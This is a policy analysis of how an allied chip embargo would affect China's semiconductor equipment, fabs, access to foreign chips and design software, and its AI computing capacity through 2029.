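Even with a working light source, China would have to protect the mirrors that EUV machines use instead of lenses, because tin from the source can quickly contaminate them. It would also need suitable resists, nearly flawless masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern) and machines to write those masks. The leading makers of mask writers are IMS, owned by Intel, and NuFlare of Japan, so an embargo could cover both.

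Triolo describes a best case in which Huawei's group makes small numbers of chips below 5 nm in 2027. He calls this speculative, and his other scenarios put the first limited use of EUV around 2030 or well after. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, though he has an obvious interest. Even if Triolo's 2030 date is right, EUV would come too late to help Chinese fabs through a three-year embargo that started now.

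China's other toolmakers are doing better, as the country's rising share of etching and deposition equipment shows. They had record revenues in 2025, but their profit margins slipped as they undercut one another for orders that used to go to foreign companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. This price war suggests that China has plenty of sellers, at least for the simpler machines. JHICC, a memory company on the US blacklist, now lets domestic suppliers test new machines and materials on a working production line.

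China is unlikely to supply parts for chip machines to the extent it does for electric cars, where Tesla's Shanghai factory now gets more than 95 percent of its parts locally. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* attributes the difference mainly to the machines' much greater complexity. Joanne Chiang, a TrendForce analyst quoted by the trade site Electronics360, expects the Chinese supply chain to improve steadily over five years, without a sudden leap to the newest nodes.

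### Foreign parts inside Chinese machines

A Chinese-branded machine may still stop working if foreign parts run out. In 2023 Pottinger published a list of the companies that supplied China's toolmakers with power supplies, vacuum systems, magnets and other subsystems. The table sorts some of these companies by whether a four-country embargo would cover them.

| Chinese toolmaker | Machines | American suppliers | Japanese and Korean suppliers | Suppliers outside the group |
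|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAURA | Deposition, etching, cleaning | MKS, CoorsTek, Advanced Energy | Kyocera, DAIHEN, Sumitomo, Kyosan | Comet, Edwards |
| AMEC | Etching, deposition | CoorsTek, Advanced Energy | DAIHEN, Sumitomo, Kyosan | Comet, Edwards |
| Piotech | Deposition | MKS, Advanced Energy | Horiba, LINTEC, DAIHEN, KoMiCo, New Power Plasma | Comet |
| ZKX | Ion implantation | Entegris | Kyocera, Matsusada | Buckley Systems |

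(Pottinger counts Edwards, which makes vacuum pumps, as American, but its headquarters are in Britain. Comet is Swiss and Buckley Systems is from New Zealand.)

The American column has become less important since 2023, because Washington has put most Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List. But McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that the allies still had no matching restrictions, and Japan is the other large supplier of subsystems. Japan's participation would therefore hurt Chinese toolmakers more than any further American rule.

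Chinese lithography machines have foreign parts too. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation, which found that the flagship Chinese DUV machine contains lenses from the German company Zeiss, which sells them only to ASML. The builders presumably got the lenses indirectly, perhaps from older ASML machines. If so, they can't build many more of their own machines until Chinese lenses are good enough. Chinese companies have reportedly developed the light source and the moving stage that carries the wafer, but Triolo warns that nobody can verify the published figures for how much of the machine is made in China.

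McGuire estimates that a fab using only Chinese machines could probably manage only 90 nm, a process that first reached the market in 2004. Triolo, who thinks the US controls have backfired, says that YMTC already has an advanced memory line with only domestic machines. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because YMTC's flash memory stacks its cells in layers and so depends more on etching and deposition, where China is strong, than on the finest lithography. "Domestic" machines can also contain many Japanese parts. McGuire's estimate also dates from before China began producing its own immersion scanners, so it may now understate what such a fab could make.

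### Advanced chips

Estimates of China's capacity at 7 nm and below vary widely. In February 2026 Nikkei's sources put output at under 20,000 wafers a month and said Beijing wanted 100,000 within one to two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC alone at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Triolo believes SMIC has enough ASML scanners for about 70,000 wafers a month, split evenly between two fabs in Shanghai, and that the national total could approach 100,000 by the end of 2026.

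Part of the gap probably comes from what each source counts. A fab may own the machines for 35,000 wafers a month long before it produces that many. The investment bank UBS estimated 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for 2025, but Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* points out that this figure covers everything from 22 or 28 nm down. Production at 7 nm would therefore be smaller. Evidence from customers also suggests that supply is tight. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) described SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate problem for Chinese AI chips than their design.

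Yields are even less certain. Triolo cites one analyst's assumption of 30 good AI processors per wafer, but elsewhere reports that SMIC gets fewer than ten from a wafer that holds about 60. These figures imply yields of 50 percent and less than 17 percent. In the model above, that difference would change output by a factor of three, a larger change than three years of embargo produced. Forecasts of how many advanced chips China would make under an embargo therefore start from a very uncertain baseline.

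Other companies add little capacity so far. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, can reportedly make 7 nm chips and may reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. The US government has already told at least one American toolmaker to stop supplying some of Hua Hong's facilities, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. Huawei's affiliated fabs are newer. Early in 2026, PengXinWei in Shenzhen was still aiming for good yields at 14 nm, with limited 7 nm production planned for late 2026, and Dongguan Guangmao is working on chips below 10 nm. An embargo would probably set these newer fabs back most, because they have few finished production lines and need their suppliers' engineers more than established fabs do.

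The American part of the embargo would change little for SMIC's most advanced fabs, because they already get no American machines or servicing. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that foreign toolmakers sell billions of dollars of equipment a year to Chinese customers whom American companies can't supply. ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from such customers from 2022 to 2024. A four-country embargo would end Tokyo Electron's sales to them, but not those of ASML, which is Dutch.

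Growth at 7 nm would most likely slow sharply and then stop, perhaps within a year or two. SMIC could use its stored scanners until it ran out of the other machines needed alongside them. Whether production then fell would depend mostly on whether China found a usable ArF resist and whether ASML kept servicing the scanners. With both, SMIC might hold its output near today's level. Without the resist, its advanced lines would stop within months. If it had the resist but lost ASML's servicing, output could plausibly decline as it did in the invented fab.

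### Mature chips and ordinary memory

China's mature fabs are in a much stronger position. SMIC's total capacity in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to 1.12 million 8-inch wafers a month, and it used 97.3 percent of that, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). That capacity equals about 500,000 a month of the 12-inch wafers that newer fabs use, many times the highest estimate of SMIC's 7 nm capacity. SMIC's orders for some power-management chips already fill its lines until the end of 2027, according to TrendForce.

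The rest of the industry is also large. By the official count, China made 484 billion chips in 2025, more than four times as many as in 2015 (Wang, 2026, *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*). Almost 60 percent of the mature fabs that opened worldwide between 2023 and 2025 were in China. Chinese foundries now fill their mature lines, raise prices and make money, largely with Chinese customers (Hsiao, 2026, *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*). An embargo wouldn't take those customers away, but fabs this full have little spare capacity, so any machine that stopped would reduce output immediately.

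Comparable wafer counts are harder to find for the memory makers, so their products and equipment are a better guide. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that CXMT began mass production of its fifth-generation memory technology in September 2026. Triolo says CXMT has had no access to American machines since January 2025, and YMTC has had none since 2022. Both companies have kept developing new products, mostly with Chinese and Japanese equipment. An embargo would cut off the Japanese equipment. YMTC should cope better than CXMT, because YMTC's planned third fab will reportedly use only Chinese machines and CXMT's memory needs finer lithography.

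Production of mature-node chips would probably keep growing during an embargo, but more slowly. Fabs could equip new lines with Chinese etching and deposition machines and Dutch scanners. Inspection tools would be harder to source, and yields might dip while fabs tested new suppliers.

Photoresist is the only input whose loss could turn this mild slowdown into a crisis, because many mature chips also need ArF resist, which China hardly produces. Older processes are less sensitive to resist quality, so a mature fab could switch to a mediocre Chinese resist and accept more faulty chips, if Chinese producers could make enough of it. They would have about six months to increase production before stocks of Japanese resist ran out or spoiled.

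## How would an embargo cut off leading-generation chips and designs?

Chinese companies use four routes to get foreign leading-generation chips. They buy finished chips, send their own designs to foreign foundries, create those designs with foreign software and licensed circuit blocks, and rent chips in data centres outside China. US controls already restrict all four, but none completely. An embargo by the four countries would stop new deliveries and most rentals almost at once, while the loss of design software would take longest to affect Chinese companies.

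### Finished chips

The US rules sort AI chips by performance. The first version, in October 2022, restricted only fast chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Connection speed mattered because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly share results. Nvidia kept the processing speed of its H100, cut the connection speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the modified chip in China as the H800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that officials had put too much weight on connection speed. Manufacturers could understate it, or sell chips with "configurable" speeds that customers adjusted later. Officials also underestimated how much a company could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

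In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection test and made total processing performance (TPP) its main measure. TPP is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could stay under the TPP limit by selling small, efficient chips for customers to combine.

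The strictest category covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower category covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2, according to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*. Chips for other uses, such as gaming, fall outside both categories if their TPP is below 4,800.

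Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit just under these limits, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. But the 2023 thresholds did not cover memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, which helps a great deal when a trained AI model answers questions.

| Nvidia chip | TPP (approx.) | Memory speed, GB per second | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
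| H800 | 15,800 | 3,350 | No licence needed until the 2023 rules |
| H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | Licence needed since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would now need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. Three months later the administration said it would allow the sales. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China.

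By then Beijing was the main obstacle. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had any "backdoors", but Chinese officials pressed companies not to buy them. Nvidia described its H20 sales in the quarter to October as insignificant.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 by total processing performance (TPP), in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a case-by-case policy for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which covers the H200 but not Blackwell.

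Under the conditions set out in the Federal Register, exports must not divert foundry capacity from American customers, an independent laboratory must test the chips before they leave the United States, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what its maker has shipped for use in the United States. To deliver the 400,000 H200s that Chinese companies reportedly got permission to buy, Nvidia would need to have shipped at least 800,000 for American use. The cap will probably stop growing as American customers move to newer chips.

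In December 2026 an H200 sale to China still needs the agreement of both the American and Chinese governments, because the Chinese government decides which of its companies may import the chips. Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents in January 2026 that H200s could not enter the country, and the government approved the first large orders only later that month. It seems to want its biggest AI companies to have some American chips without Huawei losing too many customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* criticises the American part of this arrangement as ambiguous and hard to enforce.

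A Chinese company can't avoid the licence requirement by buying through a subsidiary abroad. US officials confirmed this on 31 May 2026, after the collapse of the AI Diffusion Rule had left some doubt, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

An embargo would end the H200 licences, but its larger effect might be on chips that need no licence today. These include most gaming processors, Intel and AMD processors for ordinary servers, and the Qualcomm processors in many expensive Chinese phones. Beijing has spent years preparing its AI companies to do without Nvidia's chips. Phone makers are less prepared. Their main alternative to Qualcomm is MediaTek, a Taiwanese company that also relies on TSMC's fabs, so they could lose both suppliers at once in a Taiwan crisis.

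Chips already in China would keep working. The embargo would at first freeze the country's stock of foreign chips, and the stock would then shrink slowly as parts failed.

### Foreign foundries

A Chinese company can still have many of its own designs made abroad on the newest processes. TSMC makes Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor released in 2025, on a 3 nm process that no Chinese fab can match. US rules allow this because the chip has only 19 billion transistors and isn't for data centres. But under the foreign direct product rule, a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea needs a licence to make a powerful AI chip for a Chinese customer.

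A foundry may unknowingly make a chip that the embargo bans, because the customer supplies the layout file and tells the foundry what the chip is for. In October 2024 the Canadian company TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a die (the bare piece of silicon cut from a wafer) made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. The die matched one that TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to a maker of bitcoin-mining machines. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing any business with Huawei.

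The damage was considerable. Huawei's next processor, the 910C, combines two of these dies, so the nearly three million TSMC made would be enough for almost 1.5 million processors if all of them worked. TSMC's process was also mature and reliable, while SMIC was still throwing away a large share of its own AI dies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) responded with a foundry due-diligence rule, which took effect on 16 January 2025 and gave companies until the end of the month to comply. It tells foundries to presume that any logic chip made at 16 nm or below is a data-centre AI chip, and so needs a licence, unless there is evidence that it isn't. A foundry can overcome the presumption in three ways:

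- The designer is on a list of companies that US officials have approved.
- The designer has temporary "authorised" status, meant for companies from trusted countries.
- The foundry, or an approved packaging company, confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

The transistor count is useful because a foundry can estimate it from the chip's area and the density of the process, without relying on the customer's account of what the chip does. The count applies to the finished package because a customer could otherwise order several small dies and have another company join them. Huawei's dies were so large that they would probably have failed this test, and Sophgo would then have needed a licence.

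In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the deadline for designers to apply for full approval to 31 December, and applicants can keep their temporary authorised status for 180 days after that (*Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline*, 2026). For designers that are neither authorised nor approved, the November 2026 rule removes some of the ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, according to Morrison Foerster.

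Under an embargo, foundries would refuse Chinese designs whatever their size or purpose. That would be easier to enforce, because nobody would need to work out whether a chip was really for a phone. However, foundries would still have to detect front companies acting for Chinese designers. The governments would also have to decide what happens to unfinished wafers. If they banned only new orders, deliveries would continue for about three months while the fabs finished those wafers.

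Outside Taiwan, the fabs that can make leading-generation chips for other companies are mostly in the four embargo countries. Samsung has fabs in South Korea and Texas, TSMC has one in Arizona, Intel has its main fabs in the United States, and Japan's Rapidus is trying to start 2 nm production. Intel also makes advanced chips in Ireland, but it would have to obey American law there. If Taiwan's fabs stopped producing, the four governments could deny China almost every foreign foundry for such chips on their own.

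### Design software and licensed circuit blocks

Most Chinese companies can still buy American design software. Since August 2022 the United States has required a licence for software specially made to design gate-all-around transistors, the type that foundries use at about 3 nm and below. Companies on the Entity List, including Huawei, face much wider restrictions.

For about six weeks in 2025, all of China lost access to new chip-design software. In late May the Commerce Department began requiring Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens to get licences for sales to China. Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales and services. On 2 July Washington withdrew the requirement as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to ease its controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need for magnets.

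The episode showed how fast the United States can act, since officials only had to send a few letters. It is weaker evidence of what a long cut-off would do. No major Chinese chip company is known to have stopped work, because engineers could keep using the software they already had. But in September Synopsys said that the restrictions had disrupted the start of new chip designs in China and hurt its sales of licensed circuit blocks. That suggests Chinese companies depended heavily on American suppliers when they began a chip, but six weeks was too short to show what they would do when their existing licences ran out. The restrictions also pushed some customers towards Chinese software, which an embargo planner would count as a drawback.

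Installed chip-design software keeps working until its licence expires, because customers usually run it on their own computers. A program on the customer's network checks a digital key with an expiry date, without needing to contact Synopsys or Cadence each time. If a Chinese designer had three-year licences with evenly spread renewal dates, a third would expire in the first year of an embargo and half within 18 months. Design work could be disrupted sooner than those fractions suggest, because designing a chip takes a chain of programs and losing one can hold up the rest. Software that runs on the supplier's own cloud servers could stop on the first day.

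Some companies would turn to cracked copies of design software. These might be good enough for an established process, but the software has to work with the foundry's process. A foundry gives its customers a process design kit, a set of files that describe its transistors and the rules for drawing them, and tests the kit with particular versions of the software. SMIC could keep supporting old American versions for its existing 7 nm process. For each new process, it would have to adapt them without the supplier's help or rely on less complete Chinese programs.

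Designers also license large parts of a chip from other companies. A phone processor might use cores from Arm and circuits from Synopsys or Cadence that connect it to memory. An embargo could stop new licences, updates and technical help, but Chinese companies would keep the files they already had. Arm is British, so fully cutting off its designs would require the British government's cooperation. The Japanese and US governments would have some influence, since Arm's majority owner, SoftBank, is Japanese and many of Arm's engineers work in Texas. Chinese designers could also replace Arm's cores with ones based on RISC-V, an open standard that anyone may use. The circuits that connect to memory are harder to replace because engineers have to tune them closely to the electrical behaviour of a particular manufacturing process.

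The same problem affects whole designs. If Samsung refused to make a Chinese company's chip, the company couldn't simply send the file to SMIC. Engineers first write a chip's logic as code, most of which they can reuse at another foundry. Software then builds that logic from thousands of kinds of small standard circuits that the foundry supplies, places them on the chip and draws the wires between them. Almost everything from this point on depends on the foundry's process, including the size of the circuits, the spacing of the wires, the time a signal takes to cross the chip and the heat it produces. Moving to another foundry therefore requires a new layout, new checks, new masks and usually a round of test chips, even if both foundries call their process 7 nm.

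Moving a chip design to an older process can also make the chip too big to print. If a 5 nm process fits 1.8 times as many transistors into a given area as a 7 nm process, a 600 mm² chip designed for 5 nm would grow to about 1,080 mm² at 7 nm. A standard lithography machine can't print a chip larger than about 858 mm². The designers would have to split the chip in two or remove some of its functions, and either version would use more power.

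Huawei's move from TSMC to SMIC gives a rough idea of the delay. TSMC stopped making Huawei's 5 nm Kirin 9000 in September 2020, and Huawei released the SMIC-made successor, the Kirin 9000S, in August 2023. Huawei probably spent much of that time waiting for SMIC's process to be ready, so a designer that moved to SMIC today would be faster. But it would have to redo its layout while its software licences were running out, and then compete for space on SMIC's crowded 7 nm lines.

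### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy a Blackwell chip could often rent one. The chip stayed in a country such as Malaysia, and only data crossed the border. American officials said in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology called remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that the controls were supposed to stop.

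The rule the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026 closes much of this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to bring protections on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. It has two main parts.

The first is the worldwide licence requirement for chips bound for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. It also covers customers from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, and it applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. A company also counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so the requirement covers a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary.

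"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, which is a small amount by the standards of today's AI companies. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, or about 32 million TPP. The rule adds together data centres that share resources as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several of its sites. The rule also covers a data centre that bought its chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese ones. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

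The second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule also exempts recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. This exemption could matter a good deal to a company like ByteDance, which owns TikTok. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised to take "necessary" steps, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

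The rule still leaves gaps. A Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected operators, although it would struggle to train one large model across them. The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, so customers have a reason to conceal their identity by renting through other companies. Because the rule regulates exports and transfers abroad, it appears to place few limits on chips that stay in the United States. A bill that the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026 would give the Commerce Department power over remote access itself, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

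An embargo would cut the limit from 12 million TPP to zero and end the exemption for recommendation systems. Japan, South Korea and Singapore would need to order data centres on their territory to close Chinese accounts, whoever owned the chips. This part of the embargo could work within hours, since there would be no shipments to intercept and China would have no stockpile to draw on. Customers might not have time to copy their data.

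The embargo would be hardest to enforce at data centres in other countries. Suppose a Malaysian company had 10,000 Nvidia chips and a Chinese customer willing to pay double to rent them. American law would forbid the rental, but US officials couldn't switch off the machines. They could threaten to deny the company new chips, spare parts and software support, and could put it on the Entity List. That would probably persuade an operator that planned to stay in business to refuse the customer, but perhaps not one that a Chinese company secretly controlled, in which case the Malaysian government would have to act.

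## What would happen to China's AI and computing industry?

China's AI industry would survive an embargo by the four countries, but its computing power would probably fall at first and then grow slowly. Companies could keep training models and serving customers with the AI chips they already have. But they would lose most of the computing power they rent abroad, which may be a third of their total, and would then depend on Huawei and its domestic rivals for new chips. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) already limits how many chips those suppliers can make.

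### How much computing power does China have?

Researchers usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, which measure a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers relative to Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as 1 because it has the same processing speed, although its memory is better. An H20 counts as about 0.15.

The most detailed public count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in early 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

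| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Simulation based on known overseas data centres, scaled up for unknown ones |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Units sold, multiplied by each chip's speed |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Nvidia and AMD sales to China, mostly from company filings |
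| Diverted chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | Simulation based on an earlier estimate for 2024 and later smuggling cases |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies. The figure for rented chips is the least reliable, because none of the four big American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power serves Chinese customers. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing power that Chinese models seem to need, came to nearly the same total. The match is encouraging, though two estimates this uncertain could agree by chance. The total also includes chips that have since burned out.

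*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the number of diverted chips higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The group combined two methods. The first took the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted or went missing, and scaled this up on the assumption that about a quarter of diversion comes to light. The second multiplied the number of Chinese dealers in banned chips by their likely sales. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000. If Epoch AI's combined figure replaced ChinaTalk's, China's total would be just over 3 million.

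Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power vary with what they include. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, not counting smuggled or rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. ChinaTalk puts China's share at about an eighth, including both smuggled and rented chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found a Chinese share of 15 percent in March 2025, but its sample covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

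### Why memory limits Huawei's output

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese chips in ChinaTalk's count. In Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Somala (2026) estimates that the company will make 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. That output would amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of the 23 million he expects from Nvidia. He based his estimate of Huawei's production on how many processors each source of memory could support.

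| Processor | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from China's CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and a smaller maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

On these figures, only 16 percent of Huawei's AI processors use Chinese HBM. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the United States restricted them in December 2024. The stockpile was enough for one to two million Ascend processors, and Somala expects it to run out in 2026.

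Processor dies are easier to get. The Ascend 950 has two, each about 400 square millimetres, and a wafer has room for roughly 140 dies of that size. Even if only one in six worked, making 1.5 million processors a year would take about 11,000 wafers a month, a little over half of the lowest published estimate of China's advanced capacity. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would soon stop being the bottleneck for Ascend production. However, Ascend shares SMIC's production lines with phone chips and with chips from rivals such as Cambricon. SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to packaged processor, compared with about three months at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. During an embargo, finished processors would therefore keep arriving for some months after factories ran into trouble.

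HBM is harder because the manufacturer must make good memory dies, stack them and connect them, and a fault in one layer can ruin the stack. CXMT used only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Somala estimates that even with that growth, Huawei could make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 from Chinese HBM, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

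The shortage was already visible in late 2026. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). In early December, Huawei asked prospective buyers of its next processor, the 960DT, to find their own HBM (Peddie, *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*, 2026). CXMT has begun small-scale production of HBM3E, the type that Nvidia's H200 uses, and plans a large expansion in 2027, according to TrendForce. But Downing wrote in late November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume (*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, 2026). If he is right, Somala's estimate of 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM may be too high.

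The United States already restricts China's access to foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so an embargo would do more harm by cutting off the Japanese machines and materials that CXMT needs for its expansion than by blocking HBM itself. Forecasts of Chinese HBM production in 2028 are based on the assumption that this expansion goes ahead.

### A three-year example

The amount of computing power a country has follows a simple equation:

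**computing power next year = computing power this year − retirements + new supply**

Suppose an embargo began at the start of 2027. Chinese companies might then have about 2.7 million H100-equivalents at home, which is ChinaTalk's count plus Huawei's 2026 output, and another 1 million rented abroad. The embargo ends the rentals, the imports and, in this first version, the diversion too. Huawei's output stalls at 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, roughly what it could make in 2026 with memory from Chinese suppliers. Companies retire a tenth of their chips each year. (That rate is a guess.)

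In the first year, China's total falls from 3.7 million to 2.7 million as the rentals end. It then loses 0.27 million to retirements and gains 0.5 million from Huawei, which leaves 2.93 million.

The table also shows China without an embargo, where new supply from all sources is 2 million in 2027 and grows by half each year. The rest of the world starts with about 50 million and doubles annually. That is slower than the 2.6-fold growth in total capacity in the latest year measured by Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

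| Millions of H100-equivalents | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, with embargo | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| China, without embargo | 3.7 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 11.5 |
| Rest of the world | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| China with embargo, as share of the rest | 7.4% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

After three years, China would have slightly less computing power than when the embargo began, and less than a third of what it would have without one. Its total would keep rising slowly towards 5 million, the level at which a tenth of its chips equals a year's new supply. Even without an embargo, China's total would fall from 7.4 to 2.9 percent of the rest of the world's, because its supply grows more slowly.

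The result is sensitive to smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that about 480,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally in 2025. If smuggling continued at that rate, it would almost double China's new supply under the embargo and raise the total at the end of 2029 from 3.3 million to 4.6 million. Customs enforcement could therefore matter about as much as the state of Huawei's factories.

The example also assumes that Taiwan's fabs keep working. If a crisis stopped them, the rest of the world's computing power would no longer double each year. If the remaining fabs supplied only 5 million H100-equivalents a year, that would only replace the chips being retired, and the rest of the world would stay at 50 million. China's 3.3 million would be 6.6 percent of that, close to its starting share. An embargo could then stop China from catching up, but it would not widen the gap much.

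### Training new models

Chinese companies would have enough chips to keep training models, but they would struggle to match the largest American training runs. A large run needs many fast chips working together, usually at one site. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 alone has almost two-thirds as much computing power as ChinaTalk found in the whole of China.

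Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its newest system connects up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. But Huawei's network can't carry traffic between all of them at full speed at once, so engineers have to arrange the work so that chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Somala. But the delivery company Meituan has since said it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

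The loss of rented chips might hurt training more than ChinaTalk suggests. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use overseas chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data so far. But the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other, so a large cluster in Malaysia could train a model by itself. Engineers in Beijing would only need to send it the data and collect the result. Chinese rules on sending data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than the delay.

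Embargoed AI companies would also have fewer chips for experiments. Researchers test many ideas on smaller models before a large training run. With few new chips arriving, each test would take chips away from another project or paying customers.

### Serving users

At first, China would be better equipped to run its models than to train new ones. To answer a question, a model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and then writes the answer piece by piece. It rereads much of its stored data for each piece, so how fast it writes depends mainly on memory speed. H100-equivalents measure only calculation, so they understate chips with fast memory. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents but have the combined memory speed of about 1.8 million H100s.

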